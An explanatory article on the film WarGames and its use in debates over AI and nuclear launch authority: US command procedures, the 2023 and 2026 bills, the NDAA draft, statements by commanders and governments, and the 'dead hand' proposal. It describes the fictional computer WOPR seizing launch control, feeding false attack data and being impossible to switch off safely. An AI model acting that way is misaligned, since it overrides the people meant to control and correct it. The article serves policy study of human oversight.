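# WarGames in the debate on AI and nuclear launch authority

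## What the film shows and how a real launch decision works

*WarGames* is a 1983 American thriller in which a military computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), also known as Joshua, nearly starts a nuclear war. John Badham directed it from a screenplay by Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes, and it grossed about $125 million on a $12 million budget.

More than forty years later, *WarGames* still comes up when people discuss nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence together. In June 2026, the caption to the opening picture of The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* presented the film's out-of-control machine as a future now close at hand. That September, *Nuclear War on Film* (Anderson, Parcover and Wiley, 2026), a podcast on what films get right about deterrence and how AI changes nuclear escalation, discussed it alongside *Dr. Strangelove*. A commander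 of US nuclear forces has also mentioned WOPR, the film's computer, by name. In WFDD's *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026), the historian Julian Zelizer attributes part of the film's lasting influence to its having reached ordinary viewers when most of them were just getting used to computers, and helped them picture what might go wrong. The plot probably explains more, because it combines several different accidents, and people who mention *WarGames* in an argument about AI do not all have the same one in mind.

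### The plot as a chain of decisions

The film opens with a surprise drill. Many of the Air Force officers who control land-based missiles believe the launch order is real and refuse to turn their keys. John McKittrick is an engineer at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. He concludes that the officers are the weak part of the system. IT Brew quotes his advice, "Get the men out of the loop", and describes his plan to have an electronic relay carry out the decisions recommended by WOPR, a computer that runs simulated wars continuously and learns from them. Officials agree, and WOPR takes over the missile crews' job.

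David Lightman, a high-school student in Seattle, then has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California, in search of a games company. One number connects him to WOPR, where he finds a list of games. He guesses the password that WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, left behind, which is the name of Falken's dead son, Joshua. Lightman starts Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. The simulated attack appears on NORAD's screens as a real one. Lightman hangs up, but WOPR continues the game. It sends NORAD false data showing Soviet bombers and submarines, and the officers raise the alert level step by step.

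Finally the screens show a massive Soviet first strike. The officers believe it and prepare to retaliate. Falken, whom Lightman has fetched from seclusion on an island off Oregon, persuades them to wait until they can confirm that a warhead has landed. Three bases on the target list report back unharmed, and NORAD prepares to call off its strike.

Until this point, people have decided whether to launch. Now WOPR, still trying to win, starts searching for the launch codes by brute force, and the silos have no crews who could refuse. The officers consider disconnecting it but drop the idea because the missiles will launch if the computer goes dead. Falken and Lightman set WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. WOPR finds the codes, runs through all its war scenarios in the same way, finds no winner in any of them and gives up control of the missiles. It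 says of nuclear war that "the only winning move is not to play," which is the film's best-known line.

The story contains five dangers:

- A machine launches. WOPR can fire without anyone's consent because officials gave it the crews' job.
- False data reach people who still decide. For most of the film the officers are in charge, and their screens mislead them.
- A program cannot tell a game from reality. WOPR has no quarrel with anyone and is only finishing a game that a teenager started.
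- An outsider gets in, over an ordinary telephone line.
- Nobody can safely switch the system off, since its designers arranged for a launch if it fails.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. If the officials had kept their crews, WOPR could not have fired on its own at the end, but the false attack would have looked just as convincing. Closing the telephone line would have kept Lightman out, but the program would still have mixed simulations with live warnings. The critic Roger Ebert (1983), in *WarGames movie review & film summary*, focused on that confusion between game and reality and gave an everyday example from his own word processor. It rejected a margin of 90 characters as too wide and then one of 100 as too narrow, because it read only the first two digits. He wrote that computers follow their programs even to illogical conclusions.

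### Where the story came from, and what Reagan did about it

Lasker and Parkes began in 1979 with two characters, a dying scientist modelled on Stephen Hawking and a delinquent boy clever enough to succeed him. The military plot came later, out of their research. In StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, a 2023 interview with both men, Lasker recalls meeting futurists at the Stanford Research Institute. One of them, Peter Schwartz, told the writers that the military was borrowing from Atari's video games, and that this was where their boy and scientist could meet.

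The film's writers still doubted that a boy could reach a military computer by telephone. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank, convinced them it was possible. According to Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*, Ware had helped design NORAD's software and had warned as early as 1967 that networks would let intruders move between machines. He told the writers that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

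The film's false attack also resembled a real event. Lasker recalls that while he was working on the script and wondering whether anyone would believe it, he heard on the evening news that the United States had gone on nuclear alert for three minutes because of a simulation tape in a computer. His account fits a NORAD false alarm of 9 November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live warning displays. Officers checked the sensors directly and found no missiles. The writers therefore had a recent example of one of the film's five dangers, false data on the screens of people who must decide how to respond. That example involved neither a hacker nor a machine with its own launch codes.

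In MEL Magazine's oral history *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker sums up the film's intended message about the crews as "don't get humans out of the loop". He says General James Hartinger, then NORAD's commander, agreed over a drink. By Lasker's account, Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by removing people, mentioned past false alarms, and said he slept well because he was in charge.

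The first policy to come out of the film did not concern launch authority. Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged a screening at Camp David, where the president watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was there, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan spoke first afterwards, asking whether it could really happen. On 8 June, at a White House meeting about a new missile and arms talks, Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot to his national security staff and sixteen members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, much the same question.

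Vessey came back a week later and, in Kaplan's account, said "the problem is much worse than you think." He had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), who knew how its specialists broke into communications systems. Fifteen months of memos and studies followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security. It put the NSA in charge of protecting the country's computer networks. This alarmed civil libertarians, and Congress passed a bill by Representative Jack Brooks that took the power away. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees screened clips from the film at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws, the forerunners of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

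Whether the film changed nuclear policy as well as computer security is disputed. Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), a citation from a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, credits *WarGames* and the television film *The Day After* with a profound role in reducing the threat of nuclear war. Lasker said on StarTalk that *WarGames* led Reagan to try to reduce that threat. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear or Soviet policy, though he allows that *WarGames* reinforced a commitment the president already had. The evidence better supports Weinberg, because Reagan also learned about nuclear war from other sources. Documents in National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* include the outline of a Top Secret briefing for him, which estimated that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence.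 NSDD-145, by contrast, can be traced through documents to the question Reagan asked Vessey.

Parkes worried for years about a different effect of the film. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*, that he had wondered whether he and Lasker had made heroes of destructive hackers, and that he was relieved to learn of the directive. The two writers have been rather modest about AI. When the StarTalk hosts brought up a computer with power over launch codes, the writers returned to the opening scene, in which the crews fail their test and officials decide to do without them. Parkes said that stories about AI still depend on the tropes of the past twenty years, while the subject is "a much more complex issue than that".

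### From warning to launch

The real American procedure involves more people than the film's, and they sit in different places. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, ground radars then track its flight, and officers at NORAD judge whether the reports agree and how far to trust them. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that these early-warning systems already automate part of the detection and tracking.

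If the threat looks serious, the Pentagon's command centre connects the president with senior advisers, including the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces. They describe the attack and go through the options in the war plan. None of them has a veto. Only the president has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and can use it even without warning of an attack.

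The president gives the order by choosing an option and reading out a code from a personal card, which proves the president's identity to the command centre. The centre turns the order into a short coded message and sends it to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Each crew checks the message against codes in its own safe. In a missile launch centre, two officers then turn their keys together.

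A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so a president who wants to launch before the warheads land may have only minutes to decide. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks.

McKittrick's reform looks narrower than its reputation. He removes the crews, who come last in this sequence, arguing that they disobey. The real system does not rely on crews to disobey. Their task is to confirm that an order is authentic, not to judge whether it is wise. The film also merges two organisations into NORAD, which in reality gives warning of an attack and has no nuclear missiles.

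### Command, and the systems around it

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes nuclear command and control from NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapons, including planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority: the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that inform a launch decision and carry it out. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military and intelligence systems feed into them.

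The film shows both kinds of failure. When WOPR searches for the launch codes, command has failed, because nobody with authority has ordered the launch it is attempting. The phantom bombers are an NC3 failure, in which the right people still hold authority but have a false picture of what is happening. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but also well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more about decision support, in which AI sorts data, gives warning or proposes options while a person decides. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one system can pass into the next. A president might not know that AI had shaped the briefing.

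How far AI has entered nuclear systems is less clear. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. By September 2026 the summary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that integration was under way and that safety frameworks for it were missing. The two judgements are a year apart and may also rest on different definitions of integration.

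The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision before a system acts on it. France, Britain and the United States used nearly the same wording in a United Nations working paper that year. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

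The word "informing" extends the rule from the launch itself to the warning and advice that come before it. Even so, the film's officers would have met it for most of the story, since they read every alert, raised the alert level and prepared the retaliation themselves. They escaped disaster because someone insisted on an independent check, a report from the supposedly destroyed bases. A person can be in the loop without having such a check. The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't specify at what point the person should act. Gross, whom IT Brew interviewed about the film and computer security, would have people write the rules in advance and let machines enforce them, because a human who must click "approve" acts too late to stop an intruder.

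A posture review lasts only as long as an administration wants to keep it. Officials still stated the commitment after the change of president in 2025. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, telling senators in March of that year that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. But the Trump administration has been preparing its own strategy. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) described the new review as still forthcoming in early August 2026, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) followed later that month. The next review can repeat, reword or drop the 2022 sentence without a vote in Congress, which is a good part of the case for the 2023 bill that would have required human control by law.

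## The 2023 bill to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, and its successors

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the US government from spending money to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House on 26 April 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a nearly identical bill in the Senate on 1 May. Neither bill got out of committee, but in June 2026 a Senate committee put a version of the ban into the yearly defence bill.

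### What the bill would have banned

Most of the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (S. 1394) consists of findings, which give Congress's reasons and have no legal force. One quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. Another cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress. The commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Other findings concern the laws of war, the effects of a large nuclear war, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgement to treat people humanely. A "sense of Congress", which also has no legal force, follows the findings and states that artificial intelligence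 should not make any decision to launch.

The bill's only binding sentence, in section 4, bars the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to "select or engage targets" for launching one, with an autonomous weapons system that is not under meaningful human control. The U.S. House version (H.R. 2894) has the same ban in almost the same words.

The sentence's scope depends on two definitions. The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill would use the directive's wording as it stood on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not narrow the ban later by rewriting its own definition. The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection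 and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

The bill's definitions leave little room for a lawful autonomous nuclear weapon. If people really control the targets, the time and the place, the system is hardly acting on its own, even if it could. A general or a technician who controlled all three would satisfy the definition, even though only the president has launch authority. The sponsors were distinguishing humans from machines, and left other rules to settle which human decides.

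### Who backed it, and what became of it

The American Institute of Physics tracking page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democrats and 5 Republicans as cosponsors of the House bill, not including Lieu. Markey's three cosponsors in the Senate were the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and the independent Bernie Sanders.

Congress did not pass the bill, although some web pages state that it did. ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* records Senate action only on 1 May 2023, when the bill went to the Committee on Armed Services. The last action LegiScan records for the House bill is its referral on 26 April to the committees on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

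The sponsors also tried to attach the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, which makes it a good way to pass measures that would stall alone. Lieu offered an amendment in the House, and *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* (Kasperowicz) reported that it had support from both parties. In July 2023, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments, one of them based on the bill, according to Fox News (2023). The funding ban did not become law that way either.

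### Who brought up *WarGames*

The sponsors publicly argued against letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. In the joint release from his office, Senator Markey said humans alone, "not robots", should hold that power. Lieu also contrasted a human being with a robot, and Buck wanted "human beings, not machines" to have the final say. None of the three mentioned *WarGames* in the release, and the film does not appear in the bill. Markey's historical reference that July was to Robert Oppenheimer watching the first nuclear explosion 78 years earlier.

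The word "robots" is weak evidence of an allusion to WOPR, which is a computer in a bunker, and it fits dozens of other films at least as well. Early coverage didn't make the comparison either. The trade publication GovExec, in *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023), reported the bill alongside Senator Mark Warner's worries about the security of AI systems and didn't mention films.

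A year later, Rogers (2024) linked the bill to *WarGames* in an article for the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Rogers opened with the film's plot and described a computer with the autonomy to launch the whole US arsenal, which is the danger the bill addresses. Rogers also discussed the NORAD false alarm of 1979, asking whether an AI would have looked into the warning as the officers did, or whether an AI in charge would have prevented the mistake. But that alarm involved false data and human judgement, and the bill has no rule about either.

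Rogers also drew on the film's last line to suggest that, if a nuclear war has no winner, Congress might do better to remove the weapons than to make sure a human decides to launch them. A president could still start a nuclear war without violating the bill.

### The bill applied to the plot

If the bill had been law when McKittrick, the film's NORAD engineer, proposed taking the crews out of the missile silos, Pentagon lawyers would have had to decide whether WOPR was an autonomous weapons system. WOPR probably qualifies, because the definition depends on what a system can do. Although it is not a weapon by itself, it can choose targets and fire once it is connected to the missiles, as the film's ending shows.

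The lawyers would then have asked whether people kept meaningful human control. McKittrick could reasonably answer that the president would still give the order and choose an option from the war plan, which settles the targets and timing, and that the electronic relay would only do what two officers with keys had done before. The bill's definition doesn't require a person in the silo, so on that description of the project, McKittrick could remove the crews.

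His plan has a weakness, because WOPR also recommends the decisions that the relay carries out. A president who approves a computer's list of targets makes the final decision, but it is debatable whether that amounts to human control of their *selection*, particularly if the president has six minutes and no other list. The bill does not say how much a person must understand or change for control to be meaningful.

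The ending is a much clearer breach. WOPR searches for the launch codes by itself and prepares to fire at a time no person has chosen. But a spending ban restrains officials, and by then no official is making a choice it could affect. The ban could have helped only if someone had noticed before installation that the relay gave WOPR more power than the plan described. A lawyer who saw this, instead of trusting McKittrick's account, could have used section 4 to stop the project.

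The bill would not cover the false attacks in WarGames. WOPR displays phantom bombers and missiles, but people raise the alert level and prepare to retaliate. If Falken, WOPR's designer, had failed to persuade them to wait and the United States had fired real missiles in response, the launch would have met the bill's standard because humans would have controlled the targets, time, location and manner of use.

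The bill is narrower than the policy its sponsors said it would codify. The sponsors copied the 2022 posture review's words "informing and executing" into their findings, but section 4 uses neither word. In the film, missile crews handle the executing and the informing is done through screens, so section 4 does not cover the opening scene or much of what follows. The bill also does not require a way to shut a system down safely, a barrier against intruders, or a separation between war games and live warnings.

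### Why ban what policy already forbids?

One objection to the bill is that the Pentagon had already ruled out what the bill would ban. Kasperowicz reported that senior military leaders said they were following the principle, but the example came from advisers at US Central Command, who were discussing tactical decisions rather than nuclear ones. The advisers wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options, with humans keeping the final say.

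The sponsors did not dispute that the policy existed. Markey's office presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. Council for a Livable World, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, endorsed it on the same grounds. Its director, the former congressman John Tierney, said writing the existing policy into law was one more necessary safeguard.

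This is a good reply, because the executive branch can change its policies without asking Congress. Directive 3000.09, for example, normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews for an "urgent military need". Congress has responded mostly by asking for information. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the fiscal 2024 NDAA requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed under it. The fiscal 2026 act also requires written notice, with reasons, within 30 days of a waiver. Under all three rules, Congress may hear of a change only after the Pentagon has made it.

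The fiscal 2025 act also includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. This principle is closer to the role of the missile crews in the film than anything in section 4 of the 2023 bill, but no ban on spending backs the statement.

A later Congress could also repeal a ban, but only by a public vote in both chambers, whereas a new posture review needs no vote. The bill would therefore have given the policy against automated launch more protection. But that part of the policy was probably in the least danger, since Shanahan, the retired general, considers automated launch fairly easy to prohibit. The promise of human involvement in "informing" the decision would have stayed in a document that the next administration could rewrite.

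### The bills of 2026

In 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a bill that covered nuclear launch alongside other military uses of AI. She wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but her bill would bar it from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance of Americans, or using lethal force in autonomous weapons without human involvement. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), the summary her office issued in March, reserves the decision to launch "solely with the Commander in Chief", whereas the 2023 bill left open which human decides.

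Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced on 2 June. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or for "the execution of launching or detonating" one, with no exception for systems under meaningful human control. Because it includes "execution", the bill would cover McKittrick's reform. The Pentagon could not give the crews' job to an AI even if the president had made the decision, and WOPR is surely an AI, since it learns from its simulations.

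Gillibrand's bill would also partly address the kind of false attack shown on the film's screens. It lists nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) among the uses that the Pentagon may designate as high-consequence. Before fielding a system for such a use, the department would have to test it under realistic conditions and record its known limitations. A named person or chain of command would be responsible for its use. Those people would need, as far as technically feasible, enough information to understand the basis for its outputs. They would also need a procedure for referring odd results for further review, which an officer looking at WOPR's phantom bombers could have used. The bill does not require a report from the places that the missiles have supposedly hit, which is the check that saves everyone in the film.

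The target ban is harder to apply than it looks, because Gillibrand's bill also allows AI to support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgement. A program that ranks a thousand possible targets for a planner might be giving permitted advice or making a forbidden selection. The bill does not define the boundary between the two, and modern decision-support systems operate close to it.

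### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June, eight days after Gillibrand introduced the bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft does not ban using AI for nuclear targeting.

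The AI sections largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, with parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. For the nuclear clause, this was an advance on 2023, when Markey had no Republican cosponsors in the Senate. It presumably helped that the draft generally supported military AI and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

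The committee's ban is stricter than the 2023 bill on launch decisions but covers less. Because the prohibition is categorical, nobody has to argue about whether human control was meaningful. But the 2023 text also covered target selection by a system outside human control, which the committee dropped. The committee's wording is also narrower than Gillibrand's because it covers the decision to launch but not its execution, so McKittrick could again reply that the president decides and the machine carries out the order.

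The draft handles one danger in *WarGames* better than the 2023 bill, which ignored it. In the film, the officers are afraid to disconnect WOPR because the missiles will launch if the computer goes dead. The committee's general rules for autonomous weapons would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. If those rules applied to WOPR, they would forbid it from launching missiles when disconnected. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

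For weapons in general, the committee kept the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not require manual control, so a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The 2023 bill set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why the nuclear clause needs a prohibition of its own.

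The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), Gillibrand, Slotkin, Kelly and Warren were among those who voted against it. Their votes are poor evidence of what they thought of the nuclear clause, because the bill covers the entire defence programme and would authorise two new theatre-range nuclear weapons.

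The bill then stalled in the Senate over Democrats' objections to the Iran war, which were unrelated to launch authority. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*, reported that a vote to take up the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that House leaders had arranged to attach a contested voting bill, the SAVE America Act, before sending the defense bill to the Senate. President Trump had said he would sign no other bill until he received that one. On 23 July, senators withdrew the motion to consider their own defense bill, according to BillTrack50.

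In the autumn, the two chambers still had separate texts. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final act.

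The launch ban was still a proposal in late October 2026. Negotiators could keep the committee's sentence, restore the targeting ban or leave out both. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, as Lieu's and Markey's bills did. Until Congress enacts a ban, the rule that a human decides on a launch will depend mainly on assurances from presidents and commanders.

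## Commanders and governments on keeping humans in the decision

General Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022, began his Air Force career as a missile crew commander at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. In *WarGames*, WOPR takes over that job. As head of US nuclear forces, Cotton wanted AI in the systems that support a nuclear decision, but he had trouble convincing people that he did not also want it to make the decision. He used the film twice in 2024 to explain his position.

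### Cotton and the WOPR

On 13 August 2024 Cotton told reporters at STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference that they could visit his command and would "not see a WOPR there". The Washington Times (2024) reported that he hoped Russia and China understood this too, and that he also didn't want a WOPR deciding on the use of conventional weapons without humans in the loop.

That October the head of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) made the case for AI at a Defense Department intelligence conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quoted him as saying that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities", but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quoted his phrase "human led, decision support tools".

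On 19 November, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Cotton complained of reading that he just wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, then asked who had seen *WarGames*. CSIS's transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), records him calling WOPR, the film's computer, "that AI machine that everyone is scared about" and saying that STRATCOM did not have one and never would. The trade press put the film in the headline, and Air & Space Forces Magazine said in *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) not to expect *WarGames*.

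Cotton wants AI for fairly mundane work. His staff collect terabytes of data that they have no time to use, and he would like software to sort the surveillance and reconnaissance material, track the state of his forces and speed up planning. He told CSIS that if a president asked him for something new, he would now have to promise an answer in a couple of hours, and he would much rather come back with some options in a couple of minutes.

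His denial covers a machine that launches missiles, the threat at the end of the film, but leaves open how much of a list of options software may write. An officer who has two minutes to present a plan has little time to find out what the software left out, and the president has even less. Cotton seems to have seen this problem, since in the October speech he called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

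In March 2026, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

### What governments have promised

Three days before Cotton spoke at CSIS, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to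 Asia Financial. Six months earlier, at talks in Geneva, Chinese officials had refused to match the American policy.

In Lima, Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France also covered the steps that inform that decision and carry it out. The Lima sentence rules out the ending of *WarGames* but does not address the phantom bombers. The broader 2022 wording has also been hard to get into other statements. The State Department put it in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, but as Shanahan points out, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

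The Trump administration has kept the broad wording in at least one place, its 2026 report to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the report, quoted by Kimball, the United States promised that a person would always take part in both "informing and executing" a presidential order to begin or end nuclear use.

In its May 2026 report, Russia assured the conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" and called this "an immutable constant". That wording is vaguer, since a decisive role need not mean that a person approves each launch. Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which is probably still in service. The Washington Times described it as able to launch missiles automatically if sensors detect a nuclear strike after commanders have been killed or incapacitated.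 Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, nevertheless told the online magazine Coda Story that he saw little desire in Russia for autonomous nuclear operations, because its military distrusts fancy technology.

The newest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" is weak because it covers even an officer who clicks "approve" without reading.

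In September, China and the United States had taken a more practical step, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). During a false alarm, a working line would at least let one side ask the other what it is doing.

### Who has stayed out, and who could check

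Nuclear-armed governments have been much less willing to accept common rules that other countries help to write. On 1 December 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use on their own.

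The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine against. The text took favourable note of the Lima statement and of the French and British promise, so the United States, France and Britain voted against a resolution that cited their own statements. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) found that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained, which puts China among the abstainers.

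The votes do not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution asked for human control over all of NC3, not only the decision to launch, and the United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on AI. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation warning of "a global governance regime", although the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

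Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for human control over NC3 at first had unusually broad support at the NPT conference the following spring. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and the last draft left it out. The conference then failed to agree on any document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) traces the final impasse largely to a sentence about Iran.

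On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine of those countries boycotted the conference. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of the promises the other five have made.

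Nobody can currently verify those promises. Satellites can count missile silos, so Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks countries could check a freeze on launchers from a distance. Satellite images cannot show, however, whether a program ranked the warnings that reached a general. The UN resolution calls only for governments to inform others voluntarily, and Kimball says the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on what "human in the loop" means in practice. He proposes regular reports to an international group of experts, which would at least require governments to describe what they have built.

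### The case for a dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. They wrote that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit, and that a president might eventually have too little time to respond. They suggested an AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct US forces in time.

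The argument for automating retaliation deserves more respect than it usually gets. A president woken at night with six minutes to decide would not deliberate much, whereas people could choose the automated responses beforehand, calmly and with advice. An enemy would also have less reason to try to escape retaliation by killing the president first.

Press coverage compared the proposed dead hand to *WarGames*. The comparison is closer than most, because WOPR's rule that the missiles launch if it goes dead is effectively a dead hand. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal within weeks.

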